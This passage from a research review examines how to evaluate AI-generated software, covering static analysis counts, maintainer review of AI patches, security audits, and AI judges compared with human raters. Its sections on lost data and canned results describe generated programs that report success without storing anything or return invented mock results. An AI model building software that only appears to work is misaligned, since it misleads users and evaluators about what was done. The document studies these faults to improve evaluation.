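This is a narrow range for ten projects, probably because a person repaired every program before anyone scored it. The interval assumes that the ten projects are independent draws from a larger group of similar projects, which is doubtful. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) warns that evaluations of language models rarely have the large number of independent samples assumed by standard intervals, which are based on the central limit theorem (CLT). The t distribution helps with the small sample, but not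 with the lack of independence.

In the Cursor study, one person wrote all the first drafts of the descriptions and built all the applications, and may have improved with practice. The first four applications in the table average 87% and the other six average 94%. Each of the first four scored lower than any of the others. The paper doesn't state whether the table lists the applications in the order they were built. If it does, the author's skill, Cursor's models or both probably improved during the study, and the overall average of 91% mixes results from before and after that improvement. The later scores would then be a better guide to what an experienced user could achieve.

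The interval doesn't allow for larger errors from lenient raters, needs missing from the requirements files, or differences between this author and other programmers. If the raters had overlooked just one failed requirement in each application, the true mean would be about 86%, below the bottom of the interval.

The interval is most useful for predicting the average score if the same author built more applications of this kind in the same way and the same two people rated them. That average would probably be close to 91%. The uncertainty is much larger for a company whose own programmers want to build payroll software, and ten scores from one author's applications aren't enough to estimate it.

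### Design problems in the same applications

Kashif and colleagues also ran CodeScene and SonarQube on all ten applications. CodeScene reported 1,305 design issues. SonarQube reported 4,805, and 3,193 remained after the researchers removed false positives by hand.

Duplicated code was the most common problem CodeScene found, with 383 cases. The vocabulary app, for instance, has quizzes at three levels of difficulty. Six methods (blocks of code that each perform a task) produce the quizzes and their answer options. They contain about 150 lines of repeated code and only 30 unique lines. A rater would see three working quizzes, but a programmer who found a bug in one of them might have to fix it in three places and could easily forget one.

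Another 377 issues concerned methods with too many possible paths through the code. One method in the chart maker reads an uploaded file, processes the data and saves the result. It has a cyclomatic complexity of 36, so a tester would need to cover 36 independent paths to check it thoroughly. CodeScene also flagged 171 methods as too long. The CV builder has a 1,693-line file, partly because each printed CV template repeats the page structure and styling instead of sharing them.

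Some of SonarQube's findings affect users directly. It reported 194 accessibility issues, including form labels with no link to their fields and controls that respond to a mouse but not a keyboard. A rater with a mouse could fairly mark such a feature as complete, although someone who relies on a keyboard or screen reader might not be able to use it. Kashif and colleagues recommend writing accessibility into the requirements, which would also make raters check for it.

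The social app and the blog came first and second on requirements, but they also had the most design issues in SonarQube, at 46 and 39 per thousand lines, compared with an average of 19. The frameworks probably explain part of this, since 59% of SonarQube's issues were specific to one technology. CodeScene's issues were all general, and it found about 8 per thousand lines in the blog, which is the average for the ten applications. The social app still had the most, with 13.

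The study has no human-written applications for comparison, so these counts don't show that Cursor writes worse code than people do. Kashif and colleagues cite earlier research that found duplication and poor error handling to be the most common and costly problems in human-written systems too. Ten similar applications written by human programmers might have had just as many issues.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on this question. It compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. From how the two groups changed over time, He and colleagues estimated that Cursor increased static analysis warnings by 30% and code complexity by 41%. The projects that adopted it added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. The study also found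 that the extra warnings and complexity slowed later development.

Their study covers projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, when its agent was new or didn't yet exist. The projects also mixed human-written and AI-written code. The percentages may therefore be quite different for applications that Cursor wrote entirely. Still, the comparison makes it more likely that Cursor contributed to the problems in the ten applications, and that these problems aren't just the normal untidiness of software.

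### How far to trust the issue counts

The two static analysis tools agreed on little. Kashif and colleagues found 133 issues that both tools reported, about 4% of SonarQube's total and 10% of CodeScene's. SonarQube rated all of them "critical", its second-highest severity, and most were about complexity. The researchers reasonably suggest that programmers fix these first.

The other warnings could still be right despite the low overlap, which comes partly from different thresholds. CodeScene flagged 171 methods as too long and SonarQube flagged only 3, because SonarQube had a limit of 150 lines and was less likely to check the length of user interface code. *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools* (Lenarduzzi, Lujan and colleagues, 2021) likewise found little to no agreement among the tools it ran on 47 Java projects, and concluded that different tools detect different kinds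 of problem.

They also found that 18% to 86% of the warnings were correct, depending on the tool, so unfiltered counts can be very misleading. Kashif and colleagues removed about a third of SonarQube's warnings (1,612 of 4,805), which came from eight recurring patterns. In one, SonarQube flagged underscores in the WordPress plugin's class names, although WordPress recommends them to avoid name clashes. The researchers report no similar filtering of CodeScene's 1,305 issues, so that total may also include false positives.

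They removed a warning only if it clearly contradicted the documentation of the technology in question, so many warnings that a programmer might ignore remained. One SonarQube rule produced 540 of the remaining 3,193 issues. Under this rule, programmers who use React, a framework for building user interfaces, should declare what type of data each component expects. In plain JavaScript, they usually do this with a feature called PropTypes, but React has ignored PropTypes since version 19, released in December 2024. In any of the applications that use version 19, adding the declarations would remove the SonarQube warnings, but React still wouldn't check the data types.

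## What people notice that tests miss, and what people miss

Automatic tests check only what someone thought to specify, so a program can pass them all and still be hard to configure, understand or change. People who read the code often notice such problems, but they also overlook serious faults, especially when the program seems to work. The raters of the Cursor applications saw almost none of the design issues that static analysis reported, because problems like duplicated code don't show on the screen.

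### Ten developers and seven tests

Szych and Schwerk evaluated the same nine Python programs with tests, SonarQube and human review. The programs were written for a university assignment, "Building the Tree of Life from Scratch", in which a program compares the DNA of several species, draws their family tree and sorts them into clusters. To generate them, Szych and Schwerk ran the same sequence of 14 prompts three times with each model: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4. The prompts asked for production-ready code with settings that are easy to change.

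GPT-4.1 wrote both of the programs that ran without repairs, and the researchers repaired the other seven under their written rules. They copied the code unchanged from the model's answers, followed the model's instructions, fixed only what stopped the program from running, and logged each correction by type.

Seven tests then checked the output files. Three checked only whether the program had drawn a tree and written it in a valid text format. The other four compared the program's similarity scores, tree and clusters with those of a reference program that one of the researchers had written without AI.

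| Model | Corrections (attempts 1, 2, 3) | Tests passed, out of 7 | SonarQube warnings | Attempt that developers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0, 1, 0 | 4, 4, 3 | 3, 6, 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5, 2, 2 | 2, 0, 3 | 11, 4, 9 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5, 4, 4 | 3, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 6 | 3 |

The best program passed five tests. No program passed the other two, and the prompts may be partly to blame. They asked for a score "for each pair of species", and some models also compared each species with itself, which the reference program did not do. (Benchmark tests can be too strict in similar ways, as OpenAI found.)

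Ten developers, mostly experienced employees of large companies, then read one program from each model as a pull request, the form in which programmers propose code to colleagues for review. They rated 14 statements about its structure, comments and ease of use, and chose the program they would rather work with. Six chose Claude's, four chose DeepSeek's and nobody chose GPT-4.1's. Most therefore preferred Claude's program, which had passed two tests, to one that had passed five.

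Reviewers complained that the GPT-4.1 program hard-coded values that should have been configurable. This violated the prompts' requirement for easy configuration, but none of the seven tests covered it. SonarQube missed it too, and gave all nine programs its top grade for security, reliability and maintainability.

The preference for Claude over DeepSeek is much weaker evidence. If ten developers chose between two programs by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as six to four would happen about 75% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rejection of GPT-4.1. If all three programs were equally attractive, the probability that none of the ten would choose it is

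(2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7%.

Szych and Schwerk suggest that people may prefer to work with code that is less correct but better structured. Their survey can't establish this, because they didn't ask the developers whether the programs worked. The developers may not have noticed that Claude's program gave wrong results.

The choice of programs also doesn't seem to match the researchers' stated rule, which was to pick the attempt that passed the most tests and use code quality as a tie-breaker. That rule would have selected Claude's third attempt, but the developers got the first. GPT-4.1's first two attempts passed four tests each. The first ran unaided and had half as many warnings, but the developers got the second. The paper may have mislabelled some attempts. If it didn't, the developers judged two of the three models on a program that wasn't the model's best.

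### Would a maintainer accept the code?

In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison in which four maintainers of three open-source Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-generated patches, which are changes to existing code. Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the patches as attempts at 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each one.

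Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, or change their minds. METR therefore included 47 human-written patches that the projects had actually merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure as a baseline:

corrected acceptance rate = acceptance rate for the AI's patches / acceptance rate for human patches.

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its corrected rate is 34 / 68 = 50%. The test results need no such correction because every human patch passed the tests.

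Averaged over the five models, the tests' pass rate was 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate before the correction and 24.2 points higher after it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the correction. The maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the patches that passed the tests. The corrected figure is 42%, which METR describes as roughly half.

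The correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. But they may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their own projects. In that case the 68% baseline is too high and the AI patches need a larger correction. The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's published intervals omit this uncertainty. Across that range, the corrected average would lie between 28% and 41%, still well below the 58% that passed the tests.

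Some rejections were about style, but maintainers also found patches that broke other code or did not solve the problem. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but a single maintainer judged all the pytest patches and may just have been strict.

METR lists several other limits. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after a review, so the result doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable code. The maintainers worked on old problems without their usual automatic checks. The patches came from one benchmark and one agent setup. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025 and is far behind the models of late 2026.

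Patches also differ from whole projects. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, and the maintainers judged every patch against the conventions of a mature project. A generated project has no existing conventions to break, but a fault can go unnoticed in its thousands of lines. The "roughly half" figure for patches could therefore be too high or too low for generated projects.

In an earlier METR study, from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, but when METR's researchers reviewed 15 patches by hand, they judged that none was ready to merge.

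| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

The four patches that passed the tests had nearly as many problems with documentation and formatting as the patches that failed, though four is a very small sample. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four ready, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. None of the four was ready as submitted, which is a worse result than in March 2026, but the two studies used different standards. The 2025 reviewers counted missing tests as a fault, which all four patches had, while METR told the maintainers in the later study to ignore missing tests.

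### A shop that seems to work

In all these studies, the reviewers read the code. A rater who only uses the program has much less to go on. Imagine that a rater checks a generated online shop by opening an account, ordering a lamp and reading the confirmation. The shop could have all five of these faults and still get full marks:

| Fault | What the rater sees | Added check |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaw: customers can open each other's orders | Their own order, correctly displayed | Read the code that checks permissions, then log in as a second customer and request the first one's order |
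| Rare input: a large discount makes the price negative | Correct totals for ordinary orders | Read the price calculation, and run thousands of random orders through it |
| Simultaneous users: two customers' baskets get mixed up | A normal basket, since nobody else is shopping | Load testing, in which a script imitates many customers at once |
| Lost data: the order is never saved | "Thank you for your order" | Inspect the database before and after the order |
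| Canned result: every parcel is "arriving on Tuesday" | A plausible delivery date | Try very different orders, and search the code for fixed answers |

Recent studies suggest that several of these faults are common in AI-generated software.

### Security flaws

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 live web applications. Claude Code or Lovable, a platform for building applications by chatting with an AI, had written at least 90% of the code in each. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities and rated about two thirds of them as high or critical. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability.

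More than half of the vulnerabilities (55.5%) broke a security rule that the user never stated, such as requiring the server to check who is allowed to see what. Breaking such a rule often changes nothing on the screen, so neither the user nor a rater has a reason to notice.

In one application, the login code looked up the user's email address but never checked the password. It contained a comment to add the check later. A rater who logged in with the right password would have seen the required behavior, but trying a wrong password would have exposed the fault. Raters can therefore catch some security flaws by trying things that should fail. Other flaws are visible only in the code. One program called an encryption function that doesn't exist, and its error handling let it keep running without effective encryption.

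Four AI audits of each application produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. The researchers merged the duplicates and discarded cases that an AI agent found to be harmless, which left 1,287 candidates. Two of the researchers then examined each candidate in the code and on the live site, and kept it only if both considered it exploitable. Two outside security researchers separately audited 20 of the applications and found nothing new. The count is therefore fairly credible, but without a matching audit of human-written applications, it doesn't show that AI writes less secure software than people do.

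The security firm Tenzai ran a test closer to a manual evaluation. According to SecurityWeek, Tenzai had five coding agents build the same three applications from identical prompts and found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 programs. The average of 4.6 per program is close to the 5.9 that Deng and colleagues found.

The wording of a project description can affect security without affecting the requirement score. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities and had an agent running on GPT-5.6 Terra repeat the work that had led to them. With a short, non-expert prompt, the same or a similar vulnerability returned in 25.7% of runs. When the prompt also asked for production-ready code, the share fell to 11.0%. Detailed technical instructions raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed them more literally and used its own judgement less. A researcher who writes very detailed descriptions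 to make the requirements clear might therefore get less secure programs without knowing it.

An AI model can do a first security review cheaply. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models asked to look for vulnerabilities in code they had written flagged 70 of 89 cases (79%). Formal proofs had shown that all 89 were vulnerable, so the experiment can't measure how often the models would raise false alarms about safe code.

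### Rare inputs and simultaneous users

If one order in a thousand triggers a pricing fault, a rater who places 20 orders has about a 2% chance of seeing it. A script that tries 3,000 random orders has a 95% chance of triggering it. But the script will accept the wrong price unless it has the correct one to compare it with.

Knowing the right answer is a large part of the difficulty in finding faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) studied faults in code written by language models. The AI-generated test suites caught at most about 30% of them, even when the researchers supplied inputs that triggered the faults and a written description of the correct behaviour. The study excluded easy faults, so the figure for ordinary faults would be higher. Evaluators can avoid some of the problem by writing a second, simpler version of an important calculation and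 comparing the results.

One person with one browser can hardly ever find faults that appear only with several users. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes two such faults in an automated security tool whose developers wrote more than 90% of its code with the help of language models. One of the tool's services froze after a few hours because parts of the program were waiting for each other. Elsewhere, several processes wrote to the same file, so the tool sometimes submitted the wrong file. A rater who tried the tool for ten minutes would probably have seen neither fault.

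Load tests need to be heavy enough and to check the content of the answers. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes a prototype for passing conversations between AI providers. The prototype was nearly perfect with five simultaneous requests, but with 100 its success rate fell to about 28% because it mixed fragments of different conversations. A test that only checked whether the server replied would have missed this. The example illustrates the method and is not evidence about AI-written code.

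Even a heavy load test covers only the sequences of events that happen to occur while it runs. *CONCUR* (2026) tested 23 language models on 43 textbook problems about programs that do several things at once. Flawed programs of this kind can pass ordinary tests, so the study used model checking, which systematically explores the possible orders of events. Model checking is practical for short programs but quickly requires too much computation for whole applications, so evaluators of generated projects will mostly have to rely on load tests.

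### Lost data and canned results

A generated website may have a form that reports success but stores nothing. *FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren et al., 2026) measured how much this affects scores. The researchers had six coding systems, all using the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, build websites from 101 descriptions, and explicitly asked for a working backend, the part of a website that processes and stores data. An AI judge then sent requests to each backend. The researchers scored the results twice, first by the responses alone and then also requiring the database logs to confirm them.

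| System | Backend tests passed, by response alone | Passed, with confirmation from the database |
|---|---|---|
| FullStack-Dev | 83.4% | 77.8% |
| WebGen-Agent | 67.2% | 39.6% |
| OpenHands | 64.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-Code | 59.3% | 25.8% |
| TDDev | 41.2% | 10.8% |
| Bolt.diy | 35.9% | 12.7% |

About 41% of WebGen-Agent's apparent successes disappeared. Lu and colleagues built FullStack-Dev and designed the test, so FullStack-Dev's lead calls for some caution. The judge's verdicts seem reliable, though. Four student volunteers checked 200 of the backend verdicts and agreed with 94% of them.

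Scores on tests carried out on the screen changed much less. WebGen-Agent's fell from 61.4% to 56.0%, probably because many of these tests need no stored data. Skipping the database therefore does little harm in a study of simple websites, but much more in a study of shops or booking systems.

A rater should look at the database before and after an action, for example by counting the orders, placing one, and counting again. OpenHands had the right kind of data in its database for 72.5% of the database tests but passed only 35.8% of the backend tests with confirmation, so some of its websites apparently had sensible tables that the program didn't use properly. Restarting the server and logging back in is a cruder check that needs no technical skill, and it reveals whether the program kept data only in temporary memory.

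Lu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to mock data, invented content that stands in for real results. The AgileGen tool that only appeared to analyse news articles had the same fault. A rater can expose it by entering two inputs that should give opposite results, such as a sober news report and an obvious hoax. Disconnecting the database also works for many programs. If the shop's "live" sales chart still shows the same figures afterwards, someone should check the code to see where they come from.

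### How well people find faults by reading

Several of these checks depend on a person spotting errors while reading code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. They read short functions and judged whether an AI-written assertion about each one was correct. An assertion is a line of code that specifies what must be true of the function's result.

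The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were equally confident about both. They did worst on an incorrect assertion about a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. The assertion failed if the first list contained the same element twice, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error.

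To see what this means in practice, suppose that 10% of the assertions in a project are wrong, and a reviewer with these success rates keeps the ones that look right. The reviewer accepts 74% of the good ones and 51% of the bad ones, so the share of bad ones among those accepted is

(0.10 × 0.51) / (0.10 × 0.51 + 0.90 × 0.74) ≈ 7%.

That reading would reduce the share of faults only from 10% to 7%, and the reviewer would also discard a quarter of the good assertions. Assertions are unusually dense, and people may do better with ordinary code that they can run.

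Neither experience nor familiarity with AI tools predicted accuracy in this experiment. Explanations written by an AI didn't help overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were more confident than they were with no explanation. Evaluators may therefore want to remove the AI's comments before reviewing for correctness, unless they also want to judge documentation, as Szych and Schwerk did.

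Security flaws are no easier to spot. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professional developers work on small tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks didn't mention security, and only two developers caught the resulting flaws. One saw that the AI's code let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further concerns, and it named a kind of attack he hadn't considered. The interviewers had discussed security with all 14 developers just beforehand, which should have made them more alert. But one developer said he wouldn't have accepted the same result in his job, so people may be more careful when the code matters.

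Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), points to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much. People who rely on such systems accept wrong suggestions more readily and are less likely to notice omissions, such as a missing permission check.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 65% of the reviewers surveyed reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human ones, and 11% reported more. General distrust doesn't help a reviewer find specific errors, but it could lower the grade of any program labeled as AI-written. Studies that compare human and AI code should therefore hide the source, as METR did.

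At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 42 hours to read one of the Cursor applications, which average 16,965 lines. Since nobody can read everything, it makes more sense to read the riskiest parts closely. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, 60% of the vulnerabilities involved permissions, logins, or input that the program passed on without checking. It is also worth reading slowly and looking for a case that breaks the code. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers who caught an incorrect assertion had spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who missed it.

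## Automating the judgement and checking it against people

In the study costed earlier, raters spent 240 of the 454 hours judging requirements. Researchers have tried several cheaper substitutes:

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed score | Description and code | A program compares the texts or searches for placeholders | A number from 0 to 1 | Broken code on the right topic scores well |
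| User script | Running program | A script clicks, types and compares the result with a fixed answer | Pass or fail | Rejects a good program built in an unexpected way |
| AI judge that reads | Requirements and code | A language model looks for code that meets each requirement | Met or not met | Misses faults that appear only in use |
| AI judge that operates | Requirements and running program | An AI agent uses the mouse and keyboard and looks at the screen | Met, not met or unclear | Makes mistakes in using the program |

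### Scores computed from the files

Qian and colleagues scored ChatDev's programs on three computed measures. Completeness is the share of programs without placeholder code, such as a "TODO" comment where a function should be. Executability is the share that compile and run. For consistency, a language model turns the description and the code into two lists of numbers, a and b, called embeddings. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

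consistency = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The overall quality score is completeness × executability × consistency.

Yao, Lai and colleagues still used these measures in *ChatDev 2.0* (September 2026). They rebuilt the original ChatDev on a new platform and compared the two versions on SRDD, both running on GPT-4o.

| Version | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatDev | 0.967 | 0.838 | 0.792 | 0.657 |
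| Rebuilt on ChatDev 2.0 | 0.983 | 0.825 | 0.776 | 0.651 |

The first row's three averages multiply to 0.641, not 0.657, perhaps because Yao and colleagues multiplied the scores for each program before averaging. They wanted to show that the new platform could reproduce the old system. The similar scores support that, but they are much weaker evidence that either version writes useful software.

Embedding similarity measures what code is about, so it can miss errors that stop a program from working. If a calculator's "=" button should call a function named "calculate" but the code misspells the name, the button does nothing. The embedding hardly changes, because almost all the text is the same. This is why ChatDev and GPT-Engineer received nearly equal consistency scores although far more of ChatDev's programs ran.

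Comparing the code with a correct program doesn't solve this problem. In *ProjectEval*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write programs either directly or in stages that began with a checklist and an outline. With the shortest descriptions, the code written in stages was slightly more similar to the reference programs (36.4 against 35.2 out of 100), but it passed only 8.5% of the tests, compared with 16.1% for the code written directly. One program written in stages was better structured than the direct version but broke because a web address lacked one parameter.

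The completeness measure has a different weakness, because a search for "TODO" can't find a feature that the AI system forgot. A program with half its features can therefore count as complete. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* introduced E2EDevBench, a set of 50 Python projects that is unrelated to E2EDev. Of the requirements that AI systems failed to meet, it attributed only 6.4% to placeholders or empty functions and 32.4% to features missing from the code altogether.

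Comparing images may be no better. In *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark of web applications built from visual designs, a standard measure of image similarity had a correlation of 0.04 with people's ratings of how closely the pages matched the designs. The comparison used only 20 items, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

### Scripts that act as a user

ProjectEval has 20 tasks and 284 tests. Most of the website tests use a script to control a browser. The script needs the address of each page it opens, such as the one that lists a user's tasks, and every generated project may use a different address. Liu, Pan and colleagues therefore show the AI system its finished code, ask it for such details and insert its answers into the scripts. This leaves the system free to design the program, but a wrong answer can make a working program fail the tests.

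In E2EDev, the prompt itself prescribes the labels that the scripts need. The piano example described earlier shows how a requirement becomes an automatic check. Its test for the key A has five steps:

| Scenario | What the script does |
|---|---|
| Given that the page has loaded and the keys are visible | Opens the page in Chrome and waits up to ten seconds for the element labelled "piano-key-a" |
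| When the user clicks the white key for A | Clicks that element |
| Then the program must play the sound | Nothing |
| And the key must light up | Checks that the key has the style "active" |
| And the key must go dark after 150 milliseconds | Waits 150 milliseconds and checks that the style is gone |

A silent piano passes because the third step is empty. The timing check is also imprecise. A highlight that lasts only 100 milliseconds passes if it is still there when the script first checks. On a slow computer, the script might first check more than 150 milliseconds after the click, and a correct piano would then fail.

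Liu and colleagues ran all their scripts on the original applications, and every script passed. This shows that each script accepts one correct program, but not that it rejects faulty ones. Deleting the line that plays the sound and rerunning the test would have exposed the empty step.

The great advantage of scripts is that researchers can reuse them. At 3.5 hours and $0.48 in model fees per project, E2EDev took about 161 hours and $22 to prepare. Liu and colleagues then tested six methods on six language models, with three runs per project, or almost 5,000 runs in total. Human raters could not realistically have checked that many. Some of the results, as the share of requirements fully met, were:

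| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 48.7% | 46.0% | 22.4% |
| GPT-Engineer | 53.8% | 50.8% | 24.0% |
| ChatDev | 44.7% | 42.7% | 11.0% |
| MetaGPT | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ChatDev did worse than a single plain prompt with all three models, and with GPT-4o it cost 12 times as much. It did better with two larger Qwen models. All these models are now old, but the comparison is still a good reason to include a plain prompt in any study of a multi-agent system.

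Each project in E2EDevBench is based on a real Python package that has its own tests. An AI agent adapts those tests to fit the generated program without changing the program. On average, the generated programs passed 93% of the tests that the AI systems had written for their own work, but only 60% of the adapted tests. Some of this gap may come from mistakes in the adaptation.

Faulty checks seem more likely to reject good work than to accept bad work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own automatic checks, of which 24 rejected correct results and 2 accepted incorrect ones. Researchers may notice wrongful rejections more often, since nobody investigates a program that passes. But *Veritas* (2026) measured both kinds of error in checks written by AI agents for 33 tasks and found the same pattern. Most of the agents' checks rejected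 more than half of the reference solutions, partly because some agents never delivered a working check. Accepting a submission that did nothing was much less common.

### AI judges that read the code

In E2EDevBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the requirements, the generated code and the test results, and marks each requirement as implemented or not. It does this three times, and a verdict counts only if all three agree.

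Requirements without a unanimous verdict count against the AI system. For the best system, the judge marked an average of 31.3 requirements per project as implemented and 16.1 as not implemented. The system's published score of 53.5% implies about 58.5 requirements per project, so the judge was inconsistent on about 11 of them, or 19%. If the system had met all of those, its score would have been 72%.

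To check the judge, the researchers compared it with the three graduate students who marked 546 requirements in ten projects. Its correlation with each student was above 0.62. That sounds reassuring, but, as with human raters, a correlation can hide a difference in strictness. Suppose that a student marks 50 of 100 requirements as met, and the judge marks the same 50 plus another 20:

| | Student: met | Student: not met |
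|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 50 | 20 |
| Judge: not met | 0 | 30 |

The correlation is

(50 × 30 − 20 × 0) / √(70 × 30 × 50 × 50) ≈ 0.65,

although the judge has raised the score from 50% to 70%. Agreement on individual requirements is easier to interpret, because it gives the share of verdicts that would change if the student replaced the judge. In this example it is 80%. For the real judge it was 76% to 84%, compared with 78% to 88% between the students, so the judge was nearly as close to the students as they were to each other. Even these figures don't show whether the judge was too lenient or too strict, which is another reason to publish the full table.

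Similar totals can also hide disagreements between an AI judge and people. In *CheckerBench* (2026), which evaluates static analysis tools written by AI agents, the AI judge gave a positive verdict on 334 of 600 items and the human majority on 332, but they disagreed on 44 items. The judge was too generous on 23 and too strict on 21, so the errors almost cancelled out in the totals.

Judges do better when they can look for evidence. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, an agent that could search the project's files agreed with the human verdicts on 84% to 92% of requirements, depending on the system under evaluation and the information provided. A language model without these tools agreed on 60% to 84%. These results are from 2024, and current models would probably do better in both roles.

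### AI judges that operate the program

An agent that uses the program can notice a button that does nothing. The agent in *You Don't Know Until You Click* writes up to about 20 test cases for an application, runs them by clicking and typing, and marks each as passed, failed or uncertain. On 49 applications built with Lovable, it matched the verdicts of human testers on 92% of test cases, and took nine minutes and $0.26 per application. When language models scored the applications from only the code or a screenshot, their scores were about three times as far from the human scores as the agent's were.

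However, the agent was more lenient than the testers, passing 74% of the test cases while they passed 65%. If it was wrong on only 8% of cases, almost all of its mistakes must have favoured the program. On whole features, which the testers scored separately, the averages were nearly equal (73% and 74%).

Tran and colleagues gave their browser agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a fixed list of steps. The agent tests every application with the same tasks, each in a fresh browser session with a new account, and marks each step as passed or failed. This makes comparisons between systems fairer, because an agent that writes its own tests might give one system harder tests than another.

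AI judges don't always do better when they operate the program. *WebDevJudge* (2025) tested how well AI judges predict which of two web pages people prefer. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent operating the pages did worse on this task than the best judges that only inspected them, because it made mistakes in planning and carrying out its tests.

Chi and colleagues published one of the most recent comparisons in October 2026. They collected 412 requirements from 222 versions of browser games that users had built with AI agents. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the requirements either from the code alone or after also playing the game.

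| Judge | Working requirements recognised | Broken requirements recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 91.0% | 63.0% | 77.0% |
| Code and play | 92.1% | 71.1% | 81.6% |

Playing mainly helped the judge find broken features, but the judge still missed 29% of them. Stronger models did better, and the weakest of the three tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, recognised 65.2% of broken requirements when it played.

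These error rates distort a requirement score in a predictable way. If a program meets a share p of its requirements, and the judge recognises a share w of working features and b of broken ones, the expected score is

reported score = p × w + (1 − p) × (1 − b),

counting every wrong verdict as the opposite one. With the rates from the table, a program that meets 50% of its requirements would score 61%, while one that meets 91% would score 86%. The judge would shrink a gap of 41 points to 26. More than half of the faults it reported in the better program would also be false alarms, because that program has so many working features for the judge to get wrong.

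### When the human verdicts are wrong

All these comparisons treat people's verdicts as the truth, although people make mistakes too. If a person is right with probability h and the judge with probability j, and their errors on yes-or-no questions are independent, they will agree with probability

h × j + (1 − h) × (1 − j).

A perfect judge would agree with a 90% accurate person only 90% of the time. The three students in the E2EDevBench comparison agreed with each other about 83% of the time, and the judge agreed with them about 80% of the time. If the students and the judge made errors independently, each student would be about 91% accurate and the judge about 87%. That assumption is doubtful because they may all overlook the same rare fault, in which case the estimate counts them all as right.

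The way people check a judge can also hide its mistakes. For *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of changing web applications, people reviewed 300 tests carried out by a browser agent without seeing its verdicts. They judged 261 of the tests from the agent's screenshots and record of actions, and agreed with it on 95.0%. The screenshots were insufficient for the other 39, so the reviewers opened the application themselves, and agreement fell to 38.5%. Those 39 were probably harder cases, but someone who looks only at the agent's screenshots can't notice a fault on a page that the agent never opened. Reviewers should therefore operate the program themselves for at least some of the tests that look clear from the screenshots.

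Labels that people have checked may also depend heavily on a model. GPT-5.6 Luna drafted the labels that Chi and colleagues used, and a person then reviewed them. The judges were models from the same family. A feature could also count as working because the user had stopped complaining about it, when the user might only have given up.

Other researchers rely on someone else's validation. *ReLook* (2025) cites an earlier study that found over 90% agreement between people and AI judges, and did not repeat the human evaluation. This is reasonable when the judge is the same and the programs are similar, but agreement could change as programs improve and their faults become harder to see.

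The clearest example of expert error comes from SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug-fixing tasks. In 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks so that OpenAI could remove the unfair ones. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI re-examined 138 of the remaining tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

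| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious problems | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

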